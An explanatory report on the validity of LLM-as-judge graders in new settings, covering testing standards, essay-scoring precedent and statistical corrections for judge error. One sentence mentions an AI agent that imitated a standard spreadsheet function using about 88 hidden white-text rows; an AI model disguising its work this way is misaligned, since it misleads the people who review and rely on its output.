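Even if a developer keeps using the same version of a judge, it can become outdated as the models it grades improve. Rerunning the judge on the same human-rated answers won't reveal this, because it will give them much the same scores as before. The developer also needs experts to rate answers from the newer models.

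### Answers too hard for the judge to check

As graded models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to find. A weak model's wrong proof may contain an obvious arithmetic error, while a stronger model's may depend on one subtle false step. If the judge can't follow that step, it has to rely on signs such as confidence and tidy structure, which a wrong answer can have too.

Detailed criteria don't fully remove this limit, because a grader still needs to know the law well enough to apply them. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers using such criteria agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Gemma 3 reached only 0.53 with 12 billion parameters and 0.20 with 4 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right one.

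A reliable reference answer can help, but one is often unavailable for a legal opinion or a treatment plan. People can check the work, but this is slow. Krumdick and colleagues' experts took more than two and a half hours on average to grade each spreadsheet. In one of the spreadsheets, an agent had imitated a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows in white text.

### Do newer judges keep pace?

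The obvious reply is that judges improve as well. A developer who replaces the judge whenever a better one comes out may never have to rely on an outdated one. The future-proofing measure doesn't address this reply, because it keeps the judge fixed. A more relevant comparison is

$$A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

which is the new judge's accuracy on new models' answers minus the old judge's accuracy on old models' answers. If it is zero or higher, judges are keeping pace.

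We can roughly make this calculation from Singh and colleagues' scores by treating the judges trained on stronger models' answers as the new ones. The difference is positive in six of nine cases and ranges from −3.9 to +4.1 points. In this experiment, retraining was roughly enough to keep pace, even though the underlying models were no newer. But the researchers could label any number of new answers automatically because the maths problems had known solutions. In medicine or law, experts would have to label the new answers. Buckley and colleagues suggest using PrecepTron to compare new models with old results, which would save that work but assumes that the judge stays accurate on the new models' answers.

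Better evidence would come from testing each year's leading judges on answers from that year's leading models, over several years and with new expert ratings each time. Percentage agreement alone would be misleading, because even a judge that accepts everything scores higher as the graded models improve. Researchers would also need to report the share of wrong answers that each judge catches. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 15 wrong ones, so researchers would need much larger samples or a way to find more of its real mistakes.

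## What does measurement science require before a test is used in a new setting?

Schools and employers faced this problem long before LLM judges existed, because a test that works for one group of people or one decision is often convenient to reuse for another. In the United States, three professional bodies jointly publish guidance on this problem, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. They are the American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and a body for testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

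The chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014) ties validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because no test supports every interpretation. Evidence that a maths test helps to place students in the right course doesn't show that a school can use the same scores to evaluate its teachers. Likewise, evidence that an automated grader picks the better of two chatbots doesn't show that its scores can be used to decide which replies to block.

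A test can also measure less or more than its construct. An anxiety test that covers only physical reactions leaves out part of anxiety, a fault called construct underrepresentation. A maths test full of long word problems partly measures reading, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. An unchanged grader can acquire either fault in a new setting. For example, tone of voice hardly matters in emails, but it is part of being helpful on the phone, and a judge that reads transcripts misses it.

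Some measurement researchers think the *Standards* use the word "validity" too broadly. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that justifying what a score means and justifying how people use it are separate concerns. A judge's scores might reflect helpfulness accurately and still be a poor basis for replacing a support team. The dispute changes little in practice, because a company needs both kinds of evidence whichever it calls validity.

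### From a score to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument. In an early report for the testing organisation ACT, he argued that an interpretation is valid to the extent that the reasoning behind it is sound. He later divided that reasoning into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

An invented example is the claim "this judge measures helpfulness in Hindi support chats". A phone company has an LLM judge score 200 Hindi test chats with its new chatbot from 1 to 5. The average is 4.2, which is above the company's pass mark of 4, so the company launches the chatbot.

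| Inference | What the company assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A chat's score reflects how helpful that chat was | Ratings of the same chats by native Hindi speakers, and lower scores when someone edits a chat to make it less helpful |
| Generalisation | Other chats of this kind, scored on another day, would also average about 4.2 | Scores for fresh chats, repeated runs and reworded judge instructions |
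| Extrapolation | High scores on test chats mean that real customers get help | A comparison of scores on real chats with solved problems and repeat calls |
| Decision | A chatbot that averages above 4 is good enough to launch | The harm from launching a bad version or delaying a good one, and results for different groups of customers |

The usual comparison with human raters supports only the scoring inference, and only for the language in which researchers made the comparison. *Validity* adds that validation should cover how scorers reach their scores. If a test is meant to measure an essay's content, for instance, handwriting shouldn't affect the score. For an LLM judge, the obvious equivalents of handwriting are length and formatting.

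For generalisation, NISS (2015), the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, suggests asking whether scores would change with other questions, another scorer or another time. The number of chats can make the answer look better than it is. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 200 independent chats has a margin of error of about 0.14. But suppose the 200 chats cover only 20 problems, with ten chats each, and scores within a problem correlate at 0.2. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

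$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

and the margin grows to about 0.23. The true average could then be below the pass mark of 4.

Extrapolation can fail even if every score is right. Real customers may write Hindi in Latin letters, mix in English or give up halfway, and the test chats may contain none of this.

The decision needs separate evidence because a score can predict an outcome without showing what to do about it. *Validity* gives the example of a school district that keeps children with low scores on a readiness test out of kindergarten. The scores may correctly predict who will struggle, but those children might benefit most from attending. In the phone company's case, a good average could include a few chats in which the chatbot told customers they couldn't reach the emergency services.

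Strong evidence for one inference doesn't reduce the need for evidence on the others. A company could have excellent Hindi ratings for its test chats and still not know whether its customers' problems get solved.

### Which differences matter

No validation can match a new setting in every detail, so the company also needs a way to decide which differences matter. The psychologist Lee Cronbach described a study by its units, treatments, observations and settings, and distinguished the cases it sampled from the cases someone later wants to apply the result to. Shadish, Cook and Campbell use nearly the same dimensions in their 2002 textbook on experiments. For them, external validity is about whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcome measures.

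The dimensions used to generalize causal effects also apply fairly well to a judge's agreement with human raters, although that agreement isn't a causal effect. The units are the graded outputs, the treatment is the judge with its prompt, the outcome measure is the human ratings, and the setting includes the product and the date. The outcome measure is easy to forget. If a company replaces crowdworkers with nurses as its standard, it has left the validated domain even though the judge and the chats are the same.

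On this view, a difference between settings threatens external validity only if it interacts with the result. Translating a judge's instructions usually made little difference in the tests of short answers, but GPT-4 agreed markedly less with Indian raters on cultural questions. Although both are changes of "language", only the cultural questions seem to need much attention when a judge is validated for a new language.

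Shadish, Cook and Campbell also distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. If a judge agrees well with people on conversations of 5 and 30 turns, a developer can reasonably expect the same at 15 turns but can only guess at 80. Knowing why a judge fails also helps. If it misses facts in the middle of long texts, the developer can predict trouble with long contracts as well as long chats, without having tested contracts.

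### What the Standards ask of developers and users

Under the *Standards*, a test's developer supplies evidence for the uses it recommends, and anyone who uses the test in other ways must justify those uses. Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, list several of the standards that deal directly with automated scoring, because researchers in language technology seldom discuss them.

| Standard | What it asks for | What this would mean for a grader |
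|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The developer states how to interpret and use the scores, and for which population and construct | Name the languages, tasks and media |
| 1.3 | The developer makes clear when nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation, and cautions users | Warn users if the only evidence comes from short English text |
| 1.4 | A user who interprets scores in a way that lacks validation justifies it, with new evidence if necessary | The phone company justifies using an English judge in Hindi |
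| 1.8, 1.9, 1.10 | Reports describe the sample, the expert raters and the conditions of the study | Say who rated the answers and which models wrote them |
| 3.8 | Developers or users report validity evidence for relevant subgroups when a test has open-ended responses | Report results for each language |
| 3.12 | Whoever adapts a test into another language documents how they checked the adaptation and the evidence for its scores | Check a translated rubric with native speakers and with new ratings |
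| 4.19 | The documentation describes responses at each score level and the basis for the scoring algorithm | Show what a 2 and a 4 look like |
| 6.8, 6.9 | Those who score a test document the algorithm's accuracy, monitor quality and correct systematic errors | Recheck the judge after an update |

Standard 1.3 is the most demanding for people who sell graders, because it covers likely uses as well as recommended ones. A developer who knows that customers will use a grader on Hindi chats can't meet the standard simply by not mentioning languages in the documentation.

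Under Standard 1.4, how much new evidence a user needs depends on experience with similar uses and on the quality of existing data. *Validity* accepts evidence from similar settings as well as local studies, and notes that higher stakes may call for more evidence. A team that uses a judge to sort chats for later reading could reasonably gather less evidence than a hospital that uses one to approve medical advice.

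These are professional standards for testing people, and they don't bind AI developers. Part of their purpose is to protect test takers from unfair scores, and chatbots don't need that protection. But wrong scores can harm the people who use the chatbot. If a judge is too lenient when grading Hindi answers, Hindi speakers get a worse product than other users.

Commercial secrecy makes some of the standards hard to apply. NCME's *Testing Standards*, a page about the 2014 revision, acknowledges a tension between proprietary scoring algorithms and users' need to evaluate them. A company that uses an automated judge through a vendor's online service can't inspect how the judge works, so it relies on the vendor's documentation and on its own comparisons of the judge's scores with human ratings.

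### Equal scores for equal quality

Suppose the phone company also wants to know whether its chatbot is better in Hindi or in English. Agreement with native speakers in each language isn't enough to answer that. The judge's scores must also have measurement invariance, meaning that equal quality receives equal scores whichever group an item comes from. In symbols, for a score $X$, true quality $q$ and language $g$,

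$$P(X \mid q, g) = P(X \mid q)$$

Once we know the quality, knowing the language gives no further information about the score.

Researchers often test this with a simpler model, in which the average score for an item of quality $q$ in group $g$ is $a_g + b_g q$. If the judge has $a = 0.5$ in English and $a = 1.0$ in Hindi, with $b = 0.8$ in both, chats with a true quality of 4 average 3.7 in English and 4.2 in Hindi. With a pass mark of 4, the Hindi chatbot passes and the English one fails, although they are equally good. If $b$ were instead only 0.4 in Hindi, an improvement of one point in true quality would raise the score by 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Hindi, so the same engineering work would look half as effective in Hindi.

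How much invariance a developer needs therefore depends on the comparison. Ranking two chatbots in Hindi requires only that better Hindi chats get higher scores and that the judge isn't biased toward either chatbot. Comparing improvements between languages requires $b$ to be the same in each language (metric invariance). Comparing averages, or using one pass mark everywhere, requires $a$ to be the same as well (scalar invariance).

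Agreement figures may not reveal a failure of invariance. A judge's scores could correlate at 0.8 with native raters' scores in both languages even if $a$ differs between the languages. A gap between average scores doesn't prove a failure either, because the chatbot may really be worse in one language. Test developers therefore compare people of similar ability, and if their answers to a question still differ by group, the question has differential item functioning. The equivalent for a grader is to compare its scores on items whose quality is the same in both languages.

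Translation is the easy way to get such items, but a literal translation can be easier to understand than the original, or clumsier. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability in Multilingual and Multicultural Assessment Contexts* (2020) distinguishes translation from adaptation, the broader process of making a test work in another language and culture. A polite refusal in English may need different wording in Hindi to be equally polite, and someone then has to judge whether the two versions match.

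Human ratings don't fully solve the problem. If Hindi raters are stricter than English ones, a judge that matches each panel perfectly will give lower scores to equally good Hindi chats. Bilingual raters who score both sets can help expose this difference in strictness. The testing company ETS discusses a similar problem with "exported" tests, which are built for one population and then given to another. Test takers in the new population may use different colloquialisms or be less familiar with a type of question, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both populations.

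### The precedent of essay scoring

Testing companies have already dealt with much of this in automated essay scoring. ETS's scoring program, e-rater, has scored essays in two large exams, the GRE for graduate admissions and the TOEFL for learners of English. Overall, it typically agreed with human scorers about as closely as two human scorers agreed with each other.

In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared e-rater with human scorers by gender, ethnicity and country on both exams. The scores were very similar for most groups, with a few notable exceptions. The clearest was test takers from mainland China, whose English essays tended to get higher scores from e-rater than from people. The gap came from differences in how these test takers wrote, or in how human scorers responded to their writing. Ramineni and Williamson later investigated the causes at ETS and considered faults in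 both the human scoring and e-rater.

An overall figure can easily hide such a gap. Suppose a grader overrates a group that makes up 10% of test takers by half a standard deviation and underrates everyone else by 0.02. The overall difference is

$$0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.032$$

standard deviations, which would look excellent in a report.

Partly for this reason, essay scoring has separate limits for subgroups. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) collects the common limits, most of which come from a framework that ETS researchers published in 2012.

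| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human (quadratic weighted kappa) | At least 0.70 |
| Drop from human–human to machine–human kappa | At most 0.10 |
| Difference between average machine and human scores, all test takers | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

Quadratic weighted kappa penalises large errors most. Several LLM judges would have trouble meeting these limits. GPT-4's ratings of single answers in Indian languages would fail both kappa checks, although the comparison is rough because kappas with different weights aren't interchangeable. The limits are conventions, and a grader that meets them can still be unfit for a particular decision.

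Research on essay scoring also describes what agreement with human scorers can miss. One source in Wood and colleagues' review notes that a program that agrees perfectly with a single human scorer may have copied that person's errors. Another suggests asking some raters to read slowly and others to hurry. If the program measures the right thing, its scores should be closer to those of the slow readers. Madnani and Cahill warn against removing features from a program just because they add little to its accuracy. Removing a feature that measures part of the construct, such as how well an essay is organised, makes the program a worse measure of writing even though its agreement with human scorers hardly changes.

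ETS limited the harm from e-rater's errors by keeping people in the process. On the GRE, e-rater served for years as a check on a human score. The human score stood unless e-rater's differed from it too much, in which case a second person read the essay. A company could do something similar in a new language by having native speakers grade a sample of chats and reviewing those where they and the automated judge disagree.

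State testing programs now report results by subgroup. For example, the Texas Education Agency's 2024 study of its automated scoring has an appendix on how student groups performed on each question. Few validations of LLM judges are this detailed, although splitting results by language or graded model requires no new ratings if the sample already includes several languages or models.

### Is a new study always necessary?

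Personnel psychologists once believed that a test's validity depended on the workplace where it was used. A test of mental ability might predict performance well in one factory and hardly at all in the next, so employers concluded that each workplace needed its own validation. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this from 1977 onwards, arguing that much of the variation came from small samples and other flaws in the studies.

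Suppose a test's true correlation with job performance is 0.30 everywhere, and each factory studies 68 workers. The standard error of each result is

$$\frac{1 - 0.30^2}{\sqrt{68 - 1}} \approx 0.11$$

so 95% of the factories will find a correlation somewhere between about 0.08 and 0.52. A manager with a result of 0.10 would drop the test, another with 0.50 would praise it, and both would be responding to chance. Schmidt and Hunter's method, validity generalisation, subtracts the variation that sampling error should produce from the variation researchers actually see. It also allows for unreliable performance ratings and for studies in which the workers' scores cover a narrow range. If little variation remains, the average result across earlier studies is a better guide to the next factory than a small local study.

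*Validity* accepts this argument when the collection of earlier studies is large, adequately represents the kind of situation in question, and gives consistent corrected results. A small local study may then add little or even mislead. Under Standard 1.22, users should also show that their own test and outcome measure are comparable with those in the earlier studies. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often overcorrected for narrow ranges of scores, making many selection tests look more valid than they were.

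Automated graders mostly don't meet these conditions. There are many validation studies, but they cover different graders, prompts and measures of agreement. Developers also replace the graders every few months, whereas an employment test can stay much the same for decades. Few studies cover the combinations that companies need, such as long support chats in Hindi.

The results also vary too much for sampling error to explain. Across 13 medical studies, agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. If the true rate were 83% in every study and each had used 100 answers, nearly all would have found agreement between 76% and 90%. Results from smaller studies would vary more, but chance can't plausibly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on most answers to emergency cases but on fewer than a third of answers to landmark diagnostic cases. Noisy ratings also can't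 explain why Narayanan's largest judge agreed with SummEval's experts but not with its crowdworkers, because the difference remained after correcting for noise.

Schmidt and Hunter's argument is stronger for narrow grading tasks. Judges have done consistently well when they only compare an answer with a reference or check it against yes-or-no criteria written by an expert. GPT-6.1's verdicts on multiple-choice answers hardly changed across 23 languages. If further studies of that task agree, a developer adding a 24th language may learn more from the pooled results than from 100 local ratings, which would have a margin of error of about eight points. There are no similarly consistent results yet for open-ended helpfulness, where pooled results would mostly show how much judges vary.

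### Statistics that describe the answers instead of the judge

Developers can also misapply methods from measurement science. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three statistics that look attractive because they need only the judge's verdicts and no human labels.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain. Because Zhu had chosen which claims to include, the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against its list and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the claims, almost always because it marked an absent claim as present.

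One of the three statistics is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. Researchers sometimes read a low value as a sign of an unreliable judge. On Claude's verdicts KR-20 was 0.522, and on the correct verdicts it was 0.523, so a perfect judge would have looked no better. A simplified version of the formula shows why. For $K$ checklist items with an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between them,

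$$\text{KR-20} \approx \frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1 + (K - 1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With ten items and an average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ of 0.098, the formula gives 0.52. It has no term for the judge. The judge's errors can change $\bar{\rho}$, but so can the choice of answers. In simulations that held Claude's error rate fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

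Users can easily mistake the other two statistics, which concern pass-or-fail decisions, for the share of correct decisions. Claude's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark. The dependability index was 0.52 to 0.74 for those decisions, and only 0.54 to 0.68 for verdicts with no errors. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for the same error-free verdicts, because it estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of checklist items. That is useful for assessing the checklist, but it doesn't measure the judge's mistakes.

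This matters whenever the setting changes. A reliability of 0.9 on varied English answers can fall sharply on Hindi answers that are similar to one another, even if the judge makes no more mistakes. It can also stay high while the judge gets worse. Zhu's remedy is to calculate each statistic for the correct verdicts as well as the judge's, and to report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers. Both steps require human labels in the new setting, so the remedy doesn't avoid the work of labelling. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but its main point follows from the formulas and would hold for other judges.

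### How these ideas reach AI practice

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) turn much of this theory into a form for people who use LLM judges. The form has 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, a trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. The paper criticises the common assumption that earlier studies have validated LLM judges and that the results transfer to new tasks.

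Several questions on the form would catch a change of setting: whether the data were collected for a different purpose, whether the definitions of the criteria depend on the task and, if so, whether anyone has validated them in this context. Another question covers plans to maintain or retire a judge that stays in use. The paper also recommends a small pilot that mixes random cases with deliberately difficult ones, which would suit the phone company well.

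Unlike the essay-scoring limits, the cards set no pass marks. The paper reasonably leaves users to decide what is good enough, because that depends on the task. A team could therefore record a kappa of 0.2, describe its limits honestly and still use the grader. The cards can make a weak validation visible, but they don't prevent anyone from relying on it. The paper doesn't test whether teams that fill them in produce better evaluations. It draws its examples from summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and cautions that the cards may suit other uses less well.

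Official guidance is more general. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 for complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most capable models to run evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. This definition is about the model under test, but it applies indirectly to graders. If an LLM judge scores the evaluation and is less accurate outside the conditions in which it was validated, the results are a poor guide to the model's behaviour, however realistic the test is.

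In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which it was developed. In its 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST also warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests. An LLM judge is an AI system, so a company could apply both documents to its judge as well as its chatbot. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum sample size or level of agreement, so the company would still have to decide how many Hindi ratings are enough.

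## Can statistics correct for a change of setting?

Hindi ratings cost money, so the phone company might hope to measure its judge's errors in English and use them to correct the Hindi scores. Epidemiologists have long used this kind of correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well under the right conditions, but those conditions can fail in a new language without any sign in the scores.

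### From true accuracy to raw score and back

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The judge accepts $\theta q_1$ of all answers rightly and $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ wrongly, so the expected raw score is

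$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge's verdicts carry no information and there is nothing to correct.

Here is an invented example with one judge and two languages.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
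| True accuracy | 55% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |
| Raw score | 54% | 60% |
| Corrected with the English error rates | 55% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with the language's own error rates | 55% | 40% |

In the second language, the English correction makes the score slightly worse, moving it from 20 points too high to 22.5 points too high. The corrected scores also make the model appear 7.5 points more accurate in the second language than in English, when it is actually 15 points less accurate. The company couldn't detect these errors from the scores, since a judge with the English error rates would also give 60% to a model that was right 62.5% of the time.

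As with GenEval on the oldest image generators, the English raw score is nearly right only because the two kinds of error almost cancel. They cancel exactly when the true accuracy is

$$\frac{1 - q_0}{(1 - q_0) + (1 - q_1)}$$

which is 50% in English and 80% in the second language. Any model below 80% accuracy would look better than it is in the second language.

### When only the share of correct answers changes

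Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. They prove that the correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new answers, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Estimating the error rates leaves a small bias, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

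The proof works because neither rate depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. If the judge in the example had kept its 90% specificity, the raw score in the second language would have been 42%, and correcting it with the English error rates would have given exactly 40%.

The condition that the error rates stay fixed is a transport assumption, an assumption that something measured in one setting is the same in another. Lee and colleagues defend it by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets of answers, but specificity also depends on what the wrong answers are like. Suppose a judge catches 96% of obvious mistakes and 60% of subtle ones. If five in six mistakes are obvious, its specificity is 90%. If only half are obvious, the same judge's specificity is 78%.

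A new task can easily change the mix of mistakes. A new language can also make the judge worse at catching the same mistake, as happened with Jev in low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style and prompt type could also break the assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, which requires human labels in each group.

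The correction also works for grades, but it needs many more error rates. For grades from 1 to 5, the company would have to estimate how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve each grade, which takes 20 separate numbers instead of two.

### One calibration for two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when the error rates differ between settings. If a developer applies error rates from an old setting to a new one with true accuracy $\theta$, the corrected score is off by

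$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1^{\text{new}} - q_1^{\text{old}}) - (1 - \theta)(q_0^{\text{new}} - q_0^{\text{old}})}{J^{\text{old}}}$$

In the two-language example, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.225, the same 22.5 points as before. Because the formula divides by J, the same mismatch produces a larger error when the judge is poor. If J were 0.4 in the old setting instead of 0.8, the same fall in specificity would produce an error of 45 points.

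Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known, by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. For the shared calibration, Fiedler estimated each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. A company would do much the same if it had labels for its current chatbot and wanted to evaluate a new one without paying for more labels.

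The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's on biology questions, in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction with shared calibration gave the wrong winner by a wide margin, and its 95% intervals excluded zero for both judges. Separate calibration used twice as many labels, but its estimates were so uncertain that the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, gave the correct direction but overestimated the difference.

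Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The language, subject and questions were the same for both models, so changing the graded model was enough to violate the transport assumption.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology they clearly differed, a sign that shared calibration was unsafe. In maths the check gave no such sign, because the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the true difference between the two models there was only 0.3 points, while shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. Finding no clear difference in J therefore doesn't establish that shared calibration is safe.

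The judges in this study were often poor, with values of J between 0.09 and 0.67, so good judges should produce smaller errors. Fiedler shows that any method that estimates a difference in accuracy from raw scores and one shared calibration has to divide by J, so switching to another formula wouldn't remove the problem.

### What other methods assume

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average score on a large unlabelled set. It then adds the average difference between human labels and the judge's scores on a labelled sample. PPI++ also adjusts the judge's weight, so that a poor judge has little influence.

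In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (CJE), Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labelled sample to estimate the quality to expect at each judge score, then average the expected quality over the unlabelled answers. With a yes-or-no judge, the first step is to estimate what share of accepted answers, and what share of rejected ones, are correct.

The table applies each method to the second language using only the English labels. The true accuracy is 40% throughout.

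| Method | What must be the same in both languages | Estimate if specificity stays at 90% | Estimate if specificity falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 42% | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 40% | 62.5% |
| PPI | The average difference between human labels and the judge's verdicts | 43% | 61% |
| CJE, with a yes-or-no judge | The average difference between the true labels and the quality predicted from the verdicts | 45% | 60% |

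If only the share of correct answers changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction alone gives the right result, as Lee and colleagues proved. If specificity also falls, every method is off by at least 20 points, because the English labels contain no information about that fall.

In Landesberg and Narayan's own tests, this advantage came with larger errors when the calibration and test data were drawn the same way. On 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, the Rogan–Gladen correction had a typical error of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for CJE, partly because CJE uses the judge's full score instead of reducing it to yes or no. But when the researchers changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data to 30% or 70% and kept it at 51% in the test data, CJE was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than one point on average.

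CJE's audit may be its more useful contribution. For each new model or setting, Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 labels and testing whether the average difference between the labels and the predictions is zero. If it isn't, the developer either recalibrates or doesn't report a score. In one experiment, they calibrated a judge on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and audited four other setups. Three passed, including a larger model. The fourth, which had instructions to be unhelpful, failed because the method overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

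GPT-5 produced the labels in that experiment, so it tests how well a cheap judge can replace an expensive one, not how well it can replace people. The audit also tests only an average, so a judge that overrates answers about billing and underrates answers about repairs could pass if the errors cancel out.

### Reweighting the labels already collected

Another idea is to make the old labelled set resemble the new setting. If questions about refunds make up 10% of the labelled chats and 30% of the new ones, each labelled refund chat counts three times as much. In general, importance weighting gives an item with features $x$ the weight

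$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of such items in the new setting}}{\text{share of such items in the labelled set}}$$

Reweighting requires that items with the same features deserve the same label in both settings. The labelled set must also contain every kind of item found in the new setting. If it contains English chats but no Hindi ones, reweighting the English chats can't provide evidence about Hindi.

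Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found this problem even between tasks in English. Weighting worked almost perfectly on artificial data with enough overlap. But with pairs of real tasks, such as maths and summarising, a simple classifier could usually identify without error which task a text came from. After the researchers capped extreme weights, the remaining weights were nearly equal, so weighting barely changed the results.

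Nearly equal weights can look reassuring. Statisticians often check weights by calculating the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of items when all weights are the same. In Afrin and Shihab's study it was typically 23.9 out of 24. Landesberg and Narayan found something similar when they reweighted one model's stored answers to evaluate other models. After they smoothed the weights, the effective sample size was above 80%, but the method put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A high effective sample size means that a few items don't dominate. It doesn't mean that the old data cover the new setting.

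Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine weighting with prediction. They consider cases where the people who rate the answers differ from the people who will use the product. For example, crowdworkers may be younger than the users of a health chatbot. An LLM judge plays raters with particular characteristics, and a second model uses its ratings to predict human ones. The estimate is

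$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i} \hat\mu_i + \frac{1}{N_{\text{old}}}\sum_{j} \hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j - \hat\mu_j)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is a predicted rating, $Y$ a human rating and $\hat\alpha$ a weight. The first part averages the predictions over the new setting, and the second corrects that average with the weighted errors on the old labelled items. If the predictions are right on average, the errors cancel and poor weights do little harm. If the weights are right, the second part removes any bias in the predictions. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because only the predictions or the weights have to be good, not both.

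On three datasets, the method's 95% intervals contained the true average 86% to 100% of the time. PPI++'s intervals did so 3% of the time or less, because PPI++ assumes the labelled items are a random sample of the new setting. The datasets were partly or wholly simulated, and one used GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones, so the method still needs to be tested on a real change of users.

Guerdan and colleagues' doubly robust method still depends on the transport assumption, which is that a given kind of rater would give a given piece of content the same rating in both settings. In their experiments, 15 numbers calculated from the text represented the content, so any difference those numbers didn't reflect could bias the result. The method is a sensible choice when the mix of users or topics changes, but it isn't designed for a language that is missing from the labelled data.

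### Recalibrating with a few local labels

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate the share of correct answers from unlabelled data alone, such as the Hindi chats. Suppose a judge gives the same score to every answer in a new setting. The unlabelled data would look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers were correct, so a method has to give the same estimate in both cases, and that estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

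Afrin and Shihab tested judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. Among answers given a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Developers can recalibrate these probabilities with temperature scaling, which fits a single number, or Platt scaling, which fits two. Afrin and Shihab fitted these methods on one task and applied them to another, using 13 judges and eight English tasks. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight small judges and shows how often recalibration made the probabilities less accurate.

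| Method | Source of the labels | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All the other tasks | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | 9% |

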